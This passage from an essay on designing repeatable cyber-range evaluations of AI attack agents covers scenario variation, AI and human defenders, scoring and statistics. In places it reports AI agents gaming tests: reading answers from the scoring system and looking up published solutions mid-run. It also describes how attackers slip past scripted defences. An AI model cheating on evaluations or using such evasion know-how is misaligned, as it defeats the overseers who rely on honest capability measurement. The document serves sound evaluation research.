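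A scripted user is equally easy to fool in every run, but a well-written message works no better on it than a clumsy one. A language model playing the user would respond to the wording, but the evaluators would have to keep its version and instructions unchanged throughout the experiment. AISI avoided most of this problem in its early ranges by starting the agent after the break-in. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI thought attackers had many ways to obtain initial access, and that its evaluations did not have the agent manipulate users once it was inside.

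Helping a struggling team is the hardest practice to give up, because it is often the only way to see the later stages of a scenario. Almroth and Gustafsson's tool stores hints for the white team with each inject. Vykopal and colleagues also favour hints, if every team gets them equally. For an AI agent, evaluators could release a written hint after, say, 10 million tokens without a new milestone. They would then have to report those runs separately, since success with a hint is a different result from success without one. Ghanem describes a looser method, in which a person steers the agent between its commands to find out how close it is to a solution. Such attempts are useful for diagnosis but shouldn't be counted in a success rate.

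An existing library of injects is a good starting point. The Swedish template already has fields for dependencies, the actions required of the red and green teams, known issues and scoring. It has no trigger field, because the timeline sets when each inject happens. Designers would have to add the trigger, the action to take if the inject fails, and the state the inject should leave the network in.

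### Aland's controlled events

The US Department of Defense faced a related problem after Congress required it in 2002 to assess the security of its working networks during major exercises. Aland, a retired naval officer who supported these assessments, explained in 2008 why their results were hard to compare.

The unit's commander wanted the training to succeed and so set ground rules that protected important events from disruption. The agency that supplied the red team was short of people and time, and set its own limits. Within those limits, the red team usually looked for one weakness, exploited it and showed what damage it could do. The limits and the weakness were different at the next exercise. Aland concluded that the findings of any one event were "essentially unique". The evaluator had to draw lessons from these findings without controlling the network or the attackers.

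His remedy was a set of core events that the teams would perform the same way at every exercise, alongside their usual free play. The events had to use tasks the teams could already do, add no risk to the training and be consistent enough to repeat on other networks. Several of these events are useful for AI agents.

Repeated attacks along fixed routes carry over best to trials of AI agents. Aland suggests that the red team make many attempts along a few identified routes, such as the login system or a known software flaw, to estimate how often each succeeds and why it fails. An agent can make each attempt from a fresh start, but evaluators have to decide how much to tell it. If the instructions name the route, the runs measure whether the agent can carry out the attack, but testing whether it would have found the route requires runs without that information.

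Planted target files carry over almost unchanged. The evaluators place harmless files at important points in the network, and the red team has to find and remove them. The files it obtains show how deep it got, and real work isn't disrupted. On a range, each file can contain a new random string in every run, so that the agent can't guess it or recall it from elsewhere. The method's weakness is that the agent usually knows what it is looking for. If its instructions name the file, it doesn't have to recognise a valuable document among thousands of dull ones, as a spy would.

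Aland also proposed automated events that imitate the symptoms of an intrusion, such as odd traffic or data leaving the network, to test whether the network's staff notice. A range without defenders has no staff to test, but the technique is still useful for producing ordinary activity that the attacker has to distinguish from what matters.

Measures of attacker effort have to be adapted when the attacker is an AI agent. Aland compares effort to the force engineers apply when they test a material, because one can't judge how strong a network is without knowing how hard the red team tried. He would record the time, people and tools the team used, its successes and failures along each route, and whether it succeeded soon enough to matter. For an agent, the counterparts are tokens, commands and money. Hours are less reliable because they depend partly on how fast the provider's computers run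 the model. Recording effort is especially useful for interpreting failures, since giving up after 10 million tokens is much weaker evidence of inability than failing after 100 million.

His list also includes casualty testing, in which staff deliberately disable a small part of the network and watch the unit restore it. This tests defenders and has no obvious use in trials of an attacking agent.

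Aland did not want these events to replace the red team's free play. A trial of an agent needs free play too, because evaluators can't learn which attacks an agent would find by itself if it only follows a script. They should keep the network and the rules constant and let the agent choose its attack.

### When to hold a scenario fixed and when to vary it

A fixed scenario is best for finding the cause of a difference. If an agent succeeds more often after its developer changes the scaffold, and the network is exactly the same, the network can't be the reason. The scenario also includes the information the agent starts with. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the attacking agent receives only the address or address range of its entry point and, where it needs one, a login for its own attack machine. It gets no map of the internal network and no passwords for it.

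However, results from a single network can't support a conclusion about networks in general. Evaluators need variants of the network for that, and what they can learn depends on the kind of change they make.

| What changes | What a fall in the success rate suggests |
|---|---|
| Addresses and machine names | The agent was relying on remembered details or lucky guesses |
| Passwords and other credentials | The agent knew or guessed credentials that it should have had to find |
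| Layout of the network | The agent depended on one path, or explores poorly |
| Weaknesses | The agent lacks some of the skills required, or the new weaknesses are harder |

New addresses should make no difference to an agent that investigates the network properly, so changing them is an easy way to check whether it does. Passwords need more care, because replacing a dictionary word with a long random string can make an easy step impossible. The new password should be as hard to crack as the old one, which has to be replaced in every file that contains it. Changing the network's weaknesses nearly always changes the difficulty, so evaluators should treat the result as a new scenario with its own success rate.

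Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, organise such changes by dividing the description of a network into a fixed region, which the attack requires, and a free region, which the evaluator may vary. An attack on Windows domain services needs Windows machines, for example, but the monitoring software can differ. They designed the method for AI agents that defend networks, and their experiment with two simple rule-based programs shows why it is useful. Both programs read records of the same attack in three log formats and detected all five malicious stages every time. But one format put a process and its network connection in separate rows, and with that format one program could no longer identify the process responsible for two of the stages. The other program matched up the rows and could still identify it. Only the format had changed, so it explains the first program's failure.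 The experiment used one attack with 11 events, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how often agents will have this trouble.

Software can generate variants in large numbers. Yamin and Katt mention SecGen, which builds a vulnerable machine with weaknesses picked at random from a catalogue. According to Ghanem, generated ranges tend to lose the connections between distant parts of a network. In a real company, a document on one machine may reveal how another department has set up its servers. A generator that combines ready-made parts rarely produces such a clue. A sensible compromise is for a person to write the story and software to change the names, addresses, passwords and position of machines within it.

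### Routes, blocked steps and difficulty

Ghanem also finds that ranges for training people often give the player artificially few choices, because they are meant to demonstrate a particular weakness. An agent may succeed there only because there is nothing else to try. A rewritten scenario should therefore have dead ends and, if possible, more than one valid route. A second route also makes the result less dependent on a single skill. An agent with an independent 50% chance on each of two routes succeeds 75% of the time if it can try both.

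When a scenario allows several routes, its goal has to be an effect on the network rather than a list of steps. Yamin and Katt describe a Norwegian contest in which players had to change the content of a particular file on an internal machine.

The designers also have to specify which routes don't count. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reads the answer from the scoring system has not broken into the scenario's network. If an agent breaks in through a real weakness that the designers overlooked, that should count towards whether it can get in, with a note that the route was unplanned. On Cyber Czech the support staff had an account with access to every machine, and the rulebook ruled out attacks from that account. With AI agents it is safer to put such accounts out of reach than to rely on a rule.

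A scenario with only one route can also fail because an agent that gets stuck at one difficult step is never tested on the later ones. In the clearest case, "Cooling Tower", the first Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT part. AISI pointed out that this failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let a be the chance that an agent gets through the IT part, and b the chance that it then completes the industrial part. Its success rate on the whole scenario is

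s = a × b

If no run gets through the IT part, s is zero and evaluators learn nothing about b. AISI reported in May that the later checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 runs, so its b was above zero. But a rate of 30% could mean that it always passed the IT part and usually failed with the industrial equipment, or that it usually failed the IT part and always succeeded with the equipment once it got there. To estimate b directly, evaluators need a second starting point after the IT part.

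Long scenarios also produce low success rates even when no single step is hard. An agent that has a 97% chance of completing each of 32 steps, with no second attempts, completes them all only 38% of the time. Splitting the scenario helps to show whether a low success rate comes from its length or from one hard step.

Scores are most useful when they are well away from both zero and the maximum, but models have reached the maximum on some of AISI's shorter tasks, on which it allows 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimates that six of these tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same with the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, AISI says, success rates are too high to calculate how long a task the models can handle. A tight token limit makes old tasks hard again, but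 the score then depends more on how efficiently a model uses tokens.

Scores near the maximum can hide a large difference between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* argues that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a weakness. Many early comparisons missed this because both models scored close to the maximum.

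Designers can find a suitable difficulty with a few pilot runs by one weaker and one stronger model. Success rates between about 20% and 80% leave room for other models to do better or worse, and partial credit for milestones leaves more. The pilot models should resemble those in the trial. In exercises with people, Vykopal and colleagues found that adjusting the scoring after a rehearsal was misleading if the test teams differed in size or skill from the real ones. Adjusting the difficulty until one of the models under comparison fails is also unfair, because the scenario is then tailored to that model's weaknesses.

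Finally, the scenario has to stay unpublished. Ghanem notes that the solutions to public hacking challenges are effectively available online, because players like to write them up, and that a model may have learned them in training. Exercise scenarios have a similar problem on a smaller scale. After Cyber Czech, the red team explained its attacks to the participants. This was a valuable part of their training, but a secret test shouldn't then use the same weaknesses. New names and addresses won't help much if a participant has described the attack in detail, so a range owner should also replace the weaknesses and the layout. The owner might publish one retired scenario so that outsiders can judge the quality of the rest.

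### One exercise, four scenarios

As an invented example, a two-day exercise for a water company has 20 injects and a white cell. The company has an office network and a control network for its pumps. In the original scenario, the red team starts from an employee's computer and tries to stop a pump, while blue teams defend.

The designers begin by deleting 11 of the exercise's 20 injects. Eight of these are for the defenders only, such as press questions and requests for reports, and three are forms of help (a hint, a restored login and an extra hour). Of the nine left, four are actions by role-players, which scripted users now perform. The other five are network events, such as an administrator's login or a server restart, and these now depend on the agent's actions. A token budget replaces the two-day limit, and written rules replace the white cell's rulings. One person still watches each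 run and stops it if an attack leaves the range.

The designers then keep the full scenario and cut three shorter ones from it.

| Scenario | Start | Goal | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | An employee's computer | Stop the simulated pump | Whether the agent can carry out the whole intrusion |
| Office | An employee's computer | Read a planted file that only office administrators can open | Finding credentials and moving between ordinary office machines |
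| Crossing | An office administrator's account | Log in to an engineer's computer in the control network | Finding a way from the office network into the control network |
| Control | The engineer's computer | Stop the simulated pump | Understanding and operating industrial equipment |

The full scenario contains all nine events. Six belong to the office scenario, two to the crossing and one to the control network. The six office events include the four scripted user actions.

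For each later starting point, the designers have to specify what the agent already knows. An agent that had played from the beginning would reach the engineer's computer with passwords and notes, and what it had learned would depend on its route. The fairest choice is to provide the minimum that any route would have supplied. The token budget also matters, because if the full scenario and each of the three short ones allow 100 million tokens, an agent has three times as many tokens for the parts as for the whole.

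Suppose an agent attempts each scenario ten times and succeeds in nine runs on the office network, two on the crossing and eight on the control network. If it did as well on each part within the full scenario, it would complete the full scenario in 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 14%, of runs. One success in ten full runs would be consistent with this estimate, and the crossing would be the obvious obstacle. A trial of only the full scenario would have made the agent look weak without showing that it could operate the pumps.

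Now suppose the agent succeeds in nine of ten runs on every short scenario but still completes the full one only once. The same calculation predicts about seven successes, so the evaluators should check whether the length of the task caused the failures. The agent may have run out of tokens, or the scaffold may have dropped an important password when it condensed the record. The starting notes may also have given too much help, making the short scenarios easier than the corresponding parts of the full one.

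## Adding defenders while keeping runs comparable

Ranges without defenders are becoming too easy for the strongest models, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows. RAND, an American research organisation, had warned of this in June in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a set of hacking challenges. People had almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours and a chatbot to help. Claude Code solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Sperisen and colleagues expect ranges of passive machines to become too easy as well, and want tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

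Defenders are also needed to find out whether an attacker would be caught. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, the staff who watch a network and respond to alarms. AISI had said in May that it would add active defences to its ranges.

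Tests with defenders cost more, and as Sperisen and colleagues point out, their results depend on the defenders' skill. Human defenders also learn and get tired, so these tests, like one-off exercises, can't be repeated under the same conditions.

### Four kinds of defence

| Defence | Repeatability | Realism | Cost | Extra variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed security tools | High if the owner can freeze rules and versions | Real alerts, but nobody investigates them | Licences and setup, then little per run | Supplier updates, alerts left over from earlier runs |
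| Scripted responses | Highest | Low, because the reaction never adapts | Writing and testing the rules | Small differences in timing |
| AI defenders | Medium, since each run starts afresh but the model's choices vary | Adaptive, with mistakes of its own | $1.31 to $63 per one-hour session in one study | Chance, model updates, changed instructions |
| Human teams | Low | Highest | Many working days | Skill, learning, fatigue, teamwork |

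Security tools are hard to keep constant across runs. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) installed Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that detects and blocks attacks, on an eight-machine network. They attacked it with NodeZero, an automated attack program made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. Alerts from earlier runs accumulated in Microsoft's cloud, and Defender began to rate the machines as high-risk. In later runs it locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero early. Several runs in a row produced almost no useful data, although neither the attacker nor the network had changed.

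Prinos and Brush now clear the alerts and reset the risk scores after every experiment. They still have to release locked accounts by hand, and Defender's automatic behaviour varied during the evaluation. Open-source tools such as Wazuh are easier to hold constant because they follow the operator's rules, but they lack the automatic responses of the leading commercial products.

The choice of defensive tool can affect the result. When AISI let AI agents look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. Some protections may not work properly on a range. According to Help Net Security, AISI turned off Credential Guard, which protects stored Windows credentials, on Zero Energy because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines.

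A scripted response links an alert to an action, such as isolating a machine ten minutes after a malware warning. The delay stands in for the time an analyst would need. Evaluators can run one series with a ten-minute delay and another with a two-hour delay to estimate how quickly a security team would have to react to stop the agent. But a script is easy to evade. If it blocks an address after five failed logins in an hour, an agent that tries four an hour can continue indefinitely, whereas an analyst might notice the pattern.

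AI defenders can react to unforeseen attacks, and evaluators can restart them without memory of the previous run. Two studies led by researchers at the Spanish company Alias Robotics show what trials with AI defenders can establish and how easily they mislead.

### AI agents in attack-and-defence competitions

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on a Hack The Box platform where each of two teams defended a machine while attacking an identical one. Each team had one agent for defense and one for attack, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4 with the CAI scaffold. The defending agent had the administrator login to its team's machine, while the attacking agent had only the address of the other team's. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and the platform deducted points when a team's services stopped working.

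The 23 matches gave 46 team results. The p-values below are for comparisons between each measure of defence and the rate of break-ins. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two true rates were equal. Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Teams | Share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other team's machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% | |
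| Repaired at least one weakness | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | 0.019 |
| Repaired a weakness and kept services fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Did both and suffered no break-in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

Defence looked easier than attack only when a repair counted as a success regardless of what else the agent broke. Defending agents often changed settings that were not vulnerable, such as those for remote login, and disabled services. More than half of the apparently successful defenders failed once success also required full availability.

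Balassone and colleagues' data are too thin to support their conclusion that attackers and defenders are near parity under realistic conditions. For defence with full availability, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers', which is consistent with a real advantage for either side. The tasks also have no common scale, since repairing a machine with the administrator's password and breaking into one without it are different jobs.

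The 46 results were not independent either. Both teams in a match had the same type of machine, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both repaired a weakness or neither did. We would expect about 12 such matches if the teams' results were unrelated. Balassone and colleagues treated all the results as independent and called this conservative, but that assumption can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

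A permutation test that keeps each match together is safer. It counts the teams that repaired a weakness and the teams that broke in for each match, then randomly swaps the two counts within matches. If the two outcomes were equally likely, these swaps should often produce a gap as large as the real one. On the published results, the p-value rises from 0.019 to about 0.049, so the only significant finding barely remains significant.

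People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the rates do not describe fully autonomous play. Hack The Box closed the platform in June 2025, which ended the series at 23 matches and prevents anyone from repeating it there.

### "Dynamic Cyber Ranges"

The later study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, moved from single machines to whole networks. Its first phase tested AI attackers without defenders on two Hack The Box training networks. Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags on the smaller network in 77 minutes. The larger network had 15 machines and 27 flags, and the best valid result was 14 flags, by Claude Opus 4.6. Another run reached 19, but the agent had looked up published solutions. Opus 4.5 had ten attempts in one configuration, and technical faults ended eight of them before it had captured more than one flag.

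The second phase compared attacks with and without defenders. Part of it used MHBench, an open-source range, with a limit of 60 minutes per session. Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags across eight undefended scenarios. The researchers then added defenders to two of these scenarios, EquifaxSmall with 6 machines and EnterpriseA with 30. They used either one agent on a single important machine, a separate agent on every machine, or one central agent for the whole network.

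The other part used two unpublished scenarios from CYBER RANGES, a company that took part in the study and supplies exercises to armed forces and governments. Scenario A was set in a company network, and Scenario B was set in a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had a map of the network, administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, and the defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers.

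| Scenario and position of the defender | Without a defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquifaxSmall, one web server | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| EquifaxSmall, every machine | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| EquifaxSmall, central | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| EnterpriseA, one web server | 20 of 30 flags | 18 | 18 |
| EnterpriseA, one database | 20 of 30 flags | 20 | 20 |
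| EnterpriseA, one employee's machine | 20 of 30 flags | 21 | 20 |
| EnterpriseA, every machine | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| EnterpriseA, central | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario A | 6 and 11 of 13 machines (two sessions) | 6 | 11 |
| Scenario B | 3, 8, 3 and 16 machines (four sessions) | 0 | 0 |

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports one result for each of the 20 defended combinations. The eight zeros on MHBench are still convincing, because they came from two models, two networks and two arrangements, and luck is unlikely to explain them all. But on EnterpriseA the defenders got those zeros by blocking so much network traffic that every server became unreachable. A real company could not accept a defence that locks out its staff and customers. The study did not count availability, although several of the same researchers had just shown how much it matters.

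The study's main claim is that defenders cut attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% comes from Scenario A, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. The range leaves out the weaker defences in the table, several of which made no difference. The study also reports that the defender on EnterpriseA's database prevented 33% of flag captures. That figure comes from the attacker missing 10 of 30 flags, the same number it missed with no defender.

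Even the improvement in Scenario A depends on the choice of undefended session. The attacker ended one with 11 machines and the other with 6, the same number as against the Opus defender. Workstation crashes had held the attacker back in the second session, which is a reason to repeat it. The study also reports that the defender tripled the time to compromise, from about 4 hours to 12, but these are the lengths of whole sessions. In the defended session, the attacker had copied the password data of the entire domain after about four and a half hours. Comparing when the attacker reached that point with and without a defender would measure the delay better.

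In Scenario B, the undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take everything, while the defended sessions ended in less than seven hours because the attacker was making no progress. The fairest single comparison is with the first undefended session, in which the attacker took three machines in about four hours. The Opus defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, so its session was close to another undefended run. The attacker still got nothing, mostly because of strong passwords and existing limits on repeated logins. The attacker's failure against Opus might therefore have had little to do with Opus.

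The sessions also showed that a defender can give the attacker new ways in. In Scenario A, Opus changed all the domain passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to those tools, read the defender's recorded commands and found a new administrator password. In an earlier experiment, both agents used the same host, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained passwords for every machine. The researchers then gave each agent its own machine. Monitoring tools may be part of the scenario, since real intruders attack them too, but the attacker should never be able to read the defender's instructions.

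The runs support the narrow conclusion that an AI defender can stop a strong attacker on some networks, at least if the servers are allowed to go offline. There were too few runs to estimate how often it would succeed. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also argues that defended ranges will remain difficult as models improve, because the defenders will improve too. The study could not test this because its defended sessions used only one attacking model.

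### Keeping the defender constant

An attacker's success rate against an AI defender on a given scenario depends on both agents. If evaluators change the defender, they can no longer attribute a change in the success rate to the attacker. In Scenario A, for example, the same attacker took 6 machines from one defender and 11 from the other.

The choice of defender can even reverse the ranking of two attackers. Suppose model A is fast and noisy, while model B is slow and quiet. A defender that only looks for heavy scanning will catch A and miss B. One that ignores scanning but steadily closes weaknesses may be too late to stop A but in time to stop B. Evaluators who want to claim that A is the better attacker in general need to test against several defenders, and should report the result for each one separately.

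Evaluators who add a defender have to fix and publish its model version, scaffold, instructions, access rights, token budget and head start. The head start can matter as much as the model. On MHBench, defenders needed 3 to 15 minutes for their first round of protection, while an attacker facing no defender needed more than 20 minutes to take its first flag. The same defenders would have been much weaker against an attacker that took its first flag in two minutes.

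A defender that improves every year keeps the range hard, but old and new results can't then be compared. The evaluators could keep one defender unchanged for several years and add a newer one beside it. When they replace the old defender, they should run a few attackers against both to show how much harder the new one is to beat. A model with downloadable weights is the best choice for the unchanged defender, because its supplier can't update or withdraw the evaluators' copy.

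### Human teams in a planned comparison

Testing against human defenders is the best way to check whether a result holds against people, but comparing models this way requires several teams and a planned order of play. If every team faced model A on the first day and model B on the second, B would meet more experienced opponents. Randomly assigning half the teams to face B first lets analysts separate the effect of the defenders' learning from the difference between the models.

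Let D be the number of milestones by which A outperforms B against equally experienced teams, and L the number an attacker loses on the second day because the defenders have learned. Then the average difference between A and B is

D + L in teams that face A first

D − L in teams that face B first

and the mean of the two is D. Suppose A reaches 20 milestones on the first day and B reaches 12 on the second, a difference of 8. In the other half, B reaches 16 on the first day and A also reaches 16 on the second, a difference of 0. The mean is 4, so A's real advantage is 4 milestones, and learning costs the attacker another 4. With only the first half of the teams, A's lead would have looked twice as large. If the defenders are more tired than experienced on the second day, L is negative, and the method still works.

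Having each team defend against both models fails if one model teaches the defenders more than the other does. For instance, a noisy attacker might show them every weakness in their monitoring. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using a different network on the second day, which they need anyway because the team already knows the first one. For each order of the models, half the teams should start on one network and half on the other, so eight teams would give two for every combination of model order and starting network.

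The number of teams matters more than the total number of runs. Suppose an attacker's average score varies from team to team with a variance of T, and from run to run against one team with a variance of E. With k teams and n runs per team, the variance of the overall average is

T/k + E/(kn)

If the standard deviation is 2 milestones between teams and 4 between runs, the variances T and E are 4 and 16. Four teams with six runs each give a standard error of about 1.3 milestones, while twelve teams with two runs each give 1.0 for the same total of 24 runs. With only four teams, the standard error would never fall below 1.0, however often they played. Learning, which this calculation leaves out, makes repeated play by the same few teams even less attractive.

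Eight teams of five people playing for two days take 80 person-days and produce 16 runs, so a range owner will rarely use people for the main trial. Human teams are more useful for checking an AI defender. If two attacking models rank in the same order against the AI defender and against eight human teams, the results from the AI defender deserve more trust.

### AI in military exercises

Locked Shields has already involved AI in smaller roles. According to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Dijk and colleagues explored using language models to automate blue-team work there. In *Locked Shield 26* (2026), the training company Security Blue Team describes forensic material it built for that year's exercise, including working malware with an AI-powered component that generated code to smuggle data out. The material was made for human investigators to analyze, so their results would not show how well an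 AI agent can plan and carry out an intrusion.

An exercise with 16 teams on matching networks could provide that evidence. The organisers could set aside a part of each network that has no connection to the neighbours' systems and exclude it from the ranking. In that part, eight teams chosen at random would face fresh copies of one AI agent, and the other eight would face the human red team. Since each team plays once, learning between rounds would not affect the comparison. The white cell would have to keep its help and compensation out of that part of the network, and the blue teams should not know which kind of attacker they face.

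## Scoring runs without a white cell

Evaluators must judge what the agent achieved in each run by the same standard, from the first run to the two-hundredth. In Locked Shields, staff and software share the scoring, and staff can correct a result that seems unfair. Evaluators of AI agents can borrow much of that scoring system, but not the corrections by staff.

### How Locked Shields awards points

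Technical tasks, such as resisting attacks and keeping services running, usually make up 65–75% of the score, according to *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*. Reports, legal questions and media work make up the rest. Uptime carries as many points as defence against attacks, because otherwise a team could protect its machines by switching them off.

Software measures most of the uptime. In 2018 it checked 1,425 services for each of 22 teams at least once a minute, which came to 34 million checks over two days. Pihelgas (2019), in *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*, gives the formula the organisers used at the time. A service with weight W that was up for a share U of the game earned

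W × W^(U − 1) points

A service with a weight of 1,000 that was up 90% of the time earned only about 500 points. With a weight of 10, the same uptime earned 7.9 points out of 10, so important services lost a much larger share of their points to downtime. In 2021 the organisers switched to an S-shaped curve, reasoning that users tolerate a short outage, then quickly lose patience, and eventually stop caring whether a service works 5% or 10% of the time.

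Software can miss faults that a person would notice, so the simulated users' support tickets also affect the score. The longer a ticket stays open, the more points the team loses.

Staff grade reports, legal answers and media work from 0 to 12. The organisers chose 12 because some graders wanted two levels and others three or four, and the scale fits them all. Software then converts each grade into points based on the importance of the task. In earlier years graders awarded points directly, and a team with 1,600 points out of a possible 3,200 could seem to have done better than one with 350 out of 360. Evaluators of AI agents should also grade the quality of a result separately from the importance of the task.

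The white cell can also add special bonuses and penalties. The organisers keep some details of the scoring private, which lets them deal with surprises and adapt the event to what the teams need to learn. Many participants would like more openness. In a 2022 survey of blue teams, 13% of the 238 responses commented on the scoring, and the most common concern was clarity. The year before, the organisers had tried withholding the ranking to focus on individual feedback, but most teams posted their totals in the general chat.

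This flexibility is good for training but makes scores hard to compare between events, so a team that scores higher than it did a year earlier has not necessarily improved. The organisers set new category weights each year, the uptime formula has changed, and bonuses depend on what staff notice. Red team members also differ in skill, although they hold workshops beforehand to reduce the differences.

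Even within one event, teams can reach similar total scores in different ways. *Trends and challenges* describes three teams with nearly the same score. Two kept their services running but let more attacks through, while the third stopped more attacks but lost uptime, probably because of its own defensive measures.

### What to record in each run

For an AI agent, evaluators should record whether it reached the final goal, which milestones it reached, the time and tokens each one took, and any unwanted acts it committed. They shouldn't combine these into one total, because nobody can say how many milestones to deduct for an attack on an off-limits machine.

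Evaluators should use the state of the machines to check whether the agent reached the final goal. On Zero Energy, they could compare the password hash (the scrambled form of the password) that the agent submitted with the real one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a similar approach, in which the model gets a verifiable objective and no planted weakness. Such a goal can be narrow, however. Help Net Security lists this among AISI's own caveats about Zero Energy, since recovering a hash doesn't show what the agent could have done with it.

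The rules also have to specify which answer counts. In the main experiments of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the best one counted. In runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted. Extra attempts do no harm if the answer is a long random string, but a model could get any yes-or-no question right by submitting both answers.

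Milestones need evidence from the machines too. For the water company in the earlier example, the rules could look like this:

| Milestone | Sufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control an office administrator's account | The login server records a login from a machine the agent controls | The agent writes that it has the password |
| Read the planted file | The agent submits the random string in the file | The agent lists the file's name |
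| Enter the engineer's computer | The computer records a session that the agent opened | The computer answers a network request |
| Stop the pump | The controller's record shows the motor stopped for 60 seconds | The operator's screen shows an error |

The scoring programs should run where the agent can't reach them. Before the trial, evaluators should test them on one network where the goal has been reached and one where it hasn't.

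The same logs also provide the times. *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises* (Maennel, 2017) proposed measuring human teams by five timestamps, which organisers might be able to take from recordings of network traffic without interrupting anyone. Timestamps are easier to collect for an AI agent because the scaffold already records every command and token count.

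Evaluators should publish the spread of these figures as well as the best one. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy cost about $50, and the median cost was more than three times as high, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### Two models with the same average

Two invented models, A and B, each make ten runs of a scenario with 32 steps.

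| | Steps completed in each run | Mean | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 32, 32, 32, 32, 32, 14, 12, 12, 12, 10 | 22 | 5 of 10 |
| Model B | 25, 24, 23, 23, 22, 22, 21, 21, 20, 19 | 22 | 0 of 10 |

The mean does not show that A finishes half the time and B never does. An organisation worried about database theft should be more concerned about A. A developer trying to improve B would want to know what stops it between steps 19 and 25.

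The published results for the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview show a similar pattern, with much of its six-step average lead over Claude Opus 4.6 coming from three of AISI's ten runs. Those three runs were complete and account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16 across all its runs.

The best run is also a poor summary because it depends on the number of attempts. An agent that completes a scenario in 10% of runs has a 41% chance of completing it at least once in five attempts and a 65% chance in ten. In its July comparison, AISI avoids this problem by plotting averages over ten runs and labelling any best attempt it shows.

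Another weakness of means is that steps are not equal units. The 32 steps of The Last Ones would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, an average of about 38 minutes each, but a network scan may take a few minutes and reverse engineering a program may take hours. The designers also decide where one step ends and the next begins. If they had counted the last ten steps of the invented scenario as one, for a total of 23, model A would average 17.5 steps and model B 21.3, although neither had done anything differently.

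Weighting steps by the time an expert needs would help, but the estimates are rough and an agent may struggle with different steps than an expert does. It is safer to publish the share of runs that reached each milestone, because regrouping the steps wouldn't change those shares. In the example, all of B's runs and half of A's got past step 18, and only runs by A got past step 25.

### Runs that stop at the budget

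Suppose model A's five successful runs used 30, 45, 60, 70 and 90 million tokens, while the other five stopped at the limit of 100 million. The successful runs' average of 59 million understates how many tokens A needs on average, because the unfinished runs would have needed more than 100 million, if they had succeeded at all.

Statisticians call unfinished runs censored, because we know only that their true values are above the limit. If we count each one as 100 million, the average is 79.5 million, so the true average must be higher. Leaving these runs out would favor a model that either succeeds quickly or not at all.

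The number of tokens used per success avoids this problem. Model A used 795 million tokens for five successes, or 159 million per success. Someone who stopped every attempt at 100 million tokens and started again until one succeeded would use that many on average.

Evaluators can also plot the share of runs that had succeeded by each token count. For model A this is 20% at 50 million tokens, 40% at 75 million and 50% at 100 million. Since the curve is still rising at the end, 50% is a lower bound on what A could do with a larger budget. *How Inference Compute* recommends publishing such curves and calls scores like this one "budget-censored lower bounds". The curve gives the success rate for a smaller budget only if the agent didn't know its limit, since an agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may work differently.

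A flat curve is more informative. On The Last Ones, three of the five models in that study were still improving at 100 million tokens, while the oldest and the newest had levelled off. By the study's definition, a curve has levelled off if the last doubling of the token budget adds less than about 0.3 percentage points. With five runs of 32 steps, one more step in a single run adds 0.6 points, so neither model completed another step in the second half of its budget. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability early on, while the newest, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps. With the same scaffold, more tokens alone would probably not have helped either model very much.

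### Where people still have to judge

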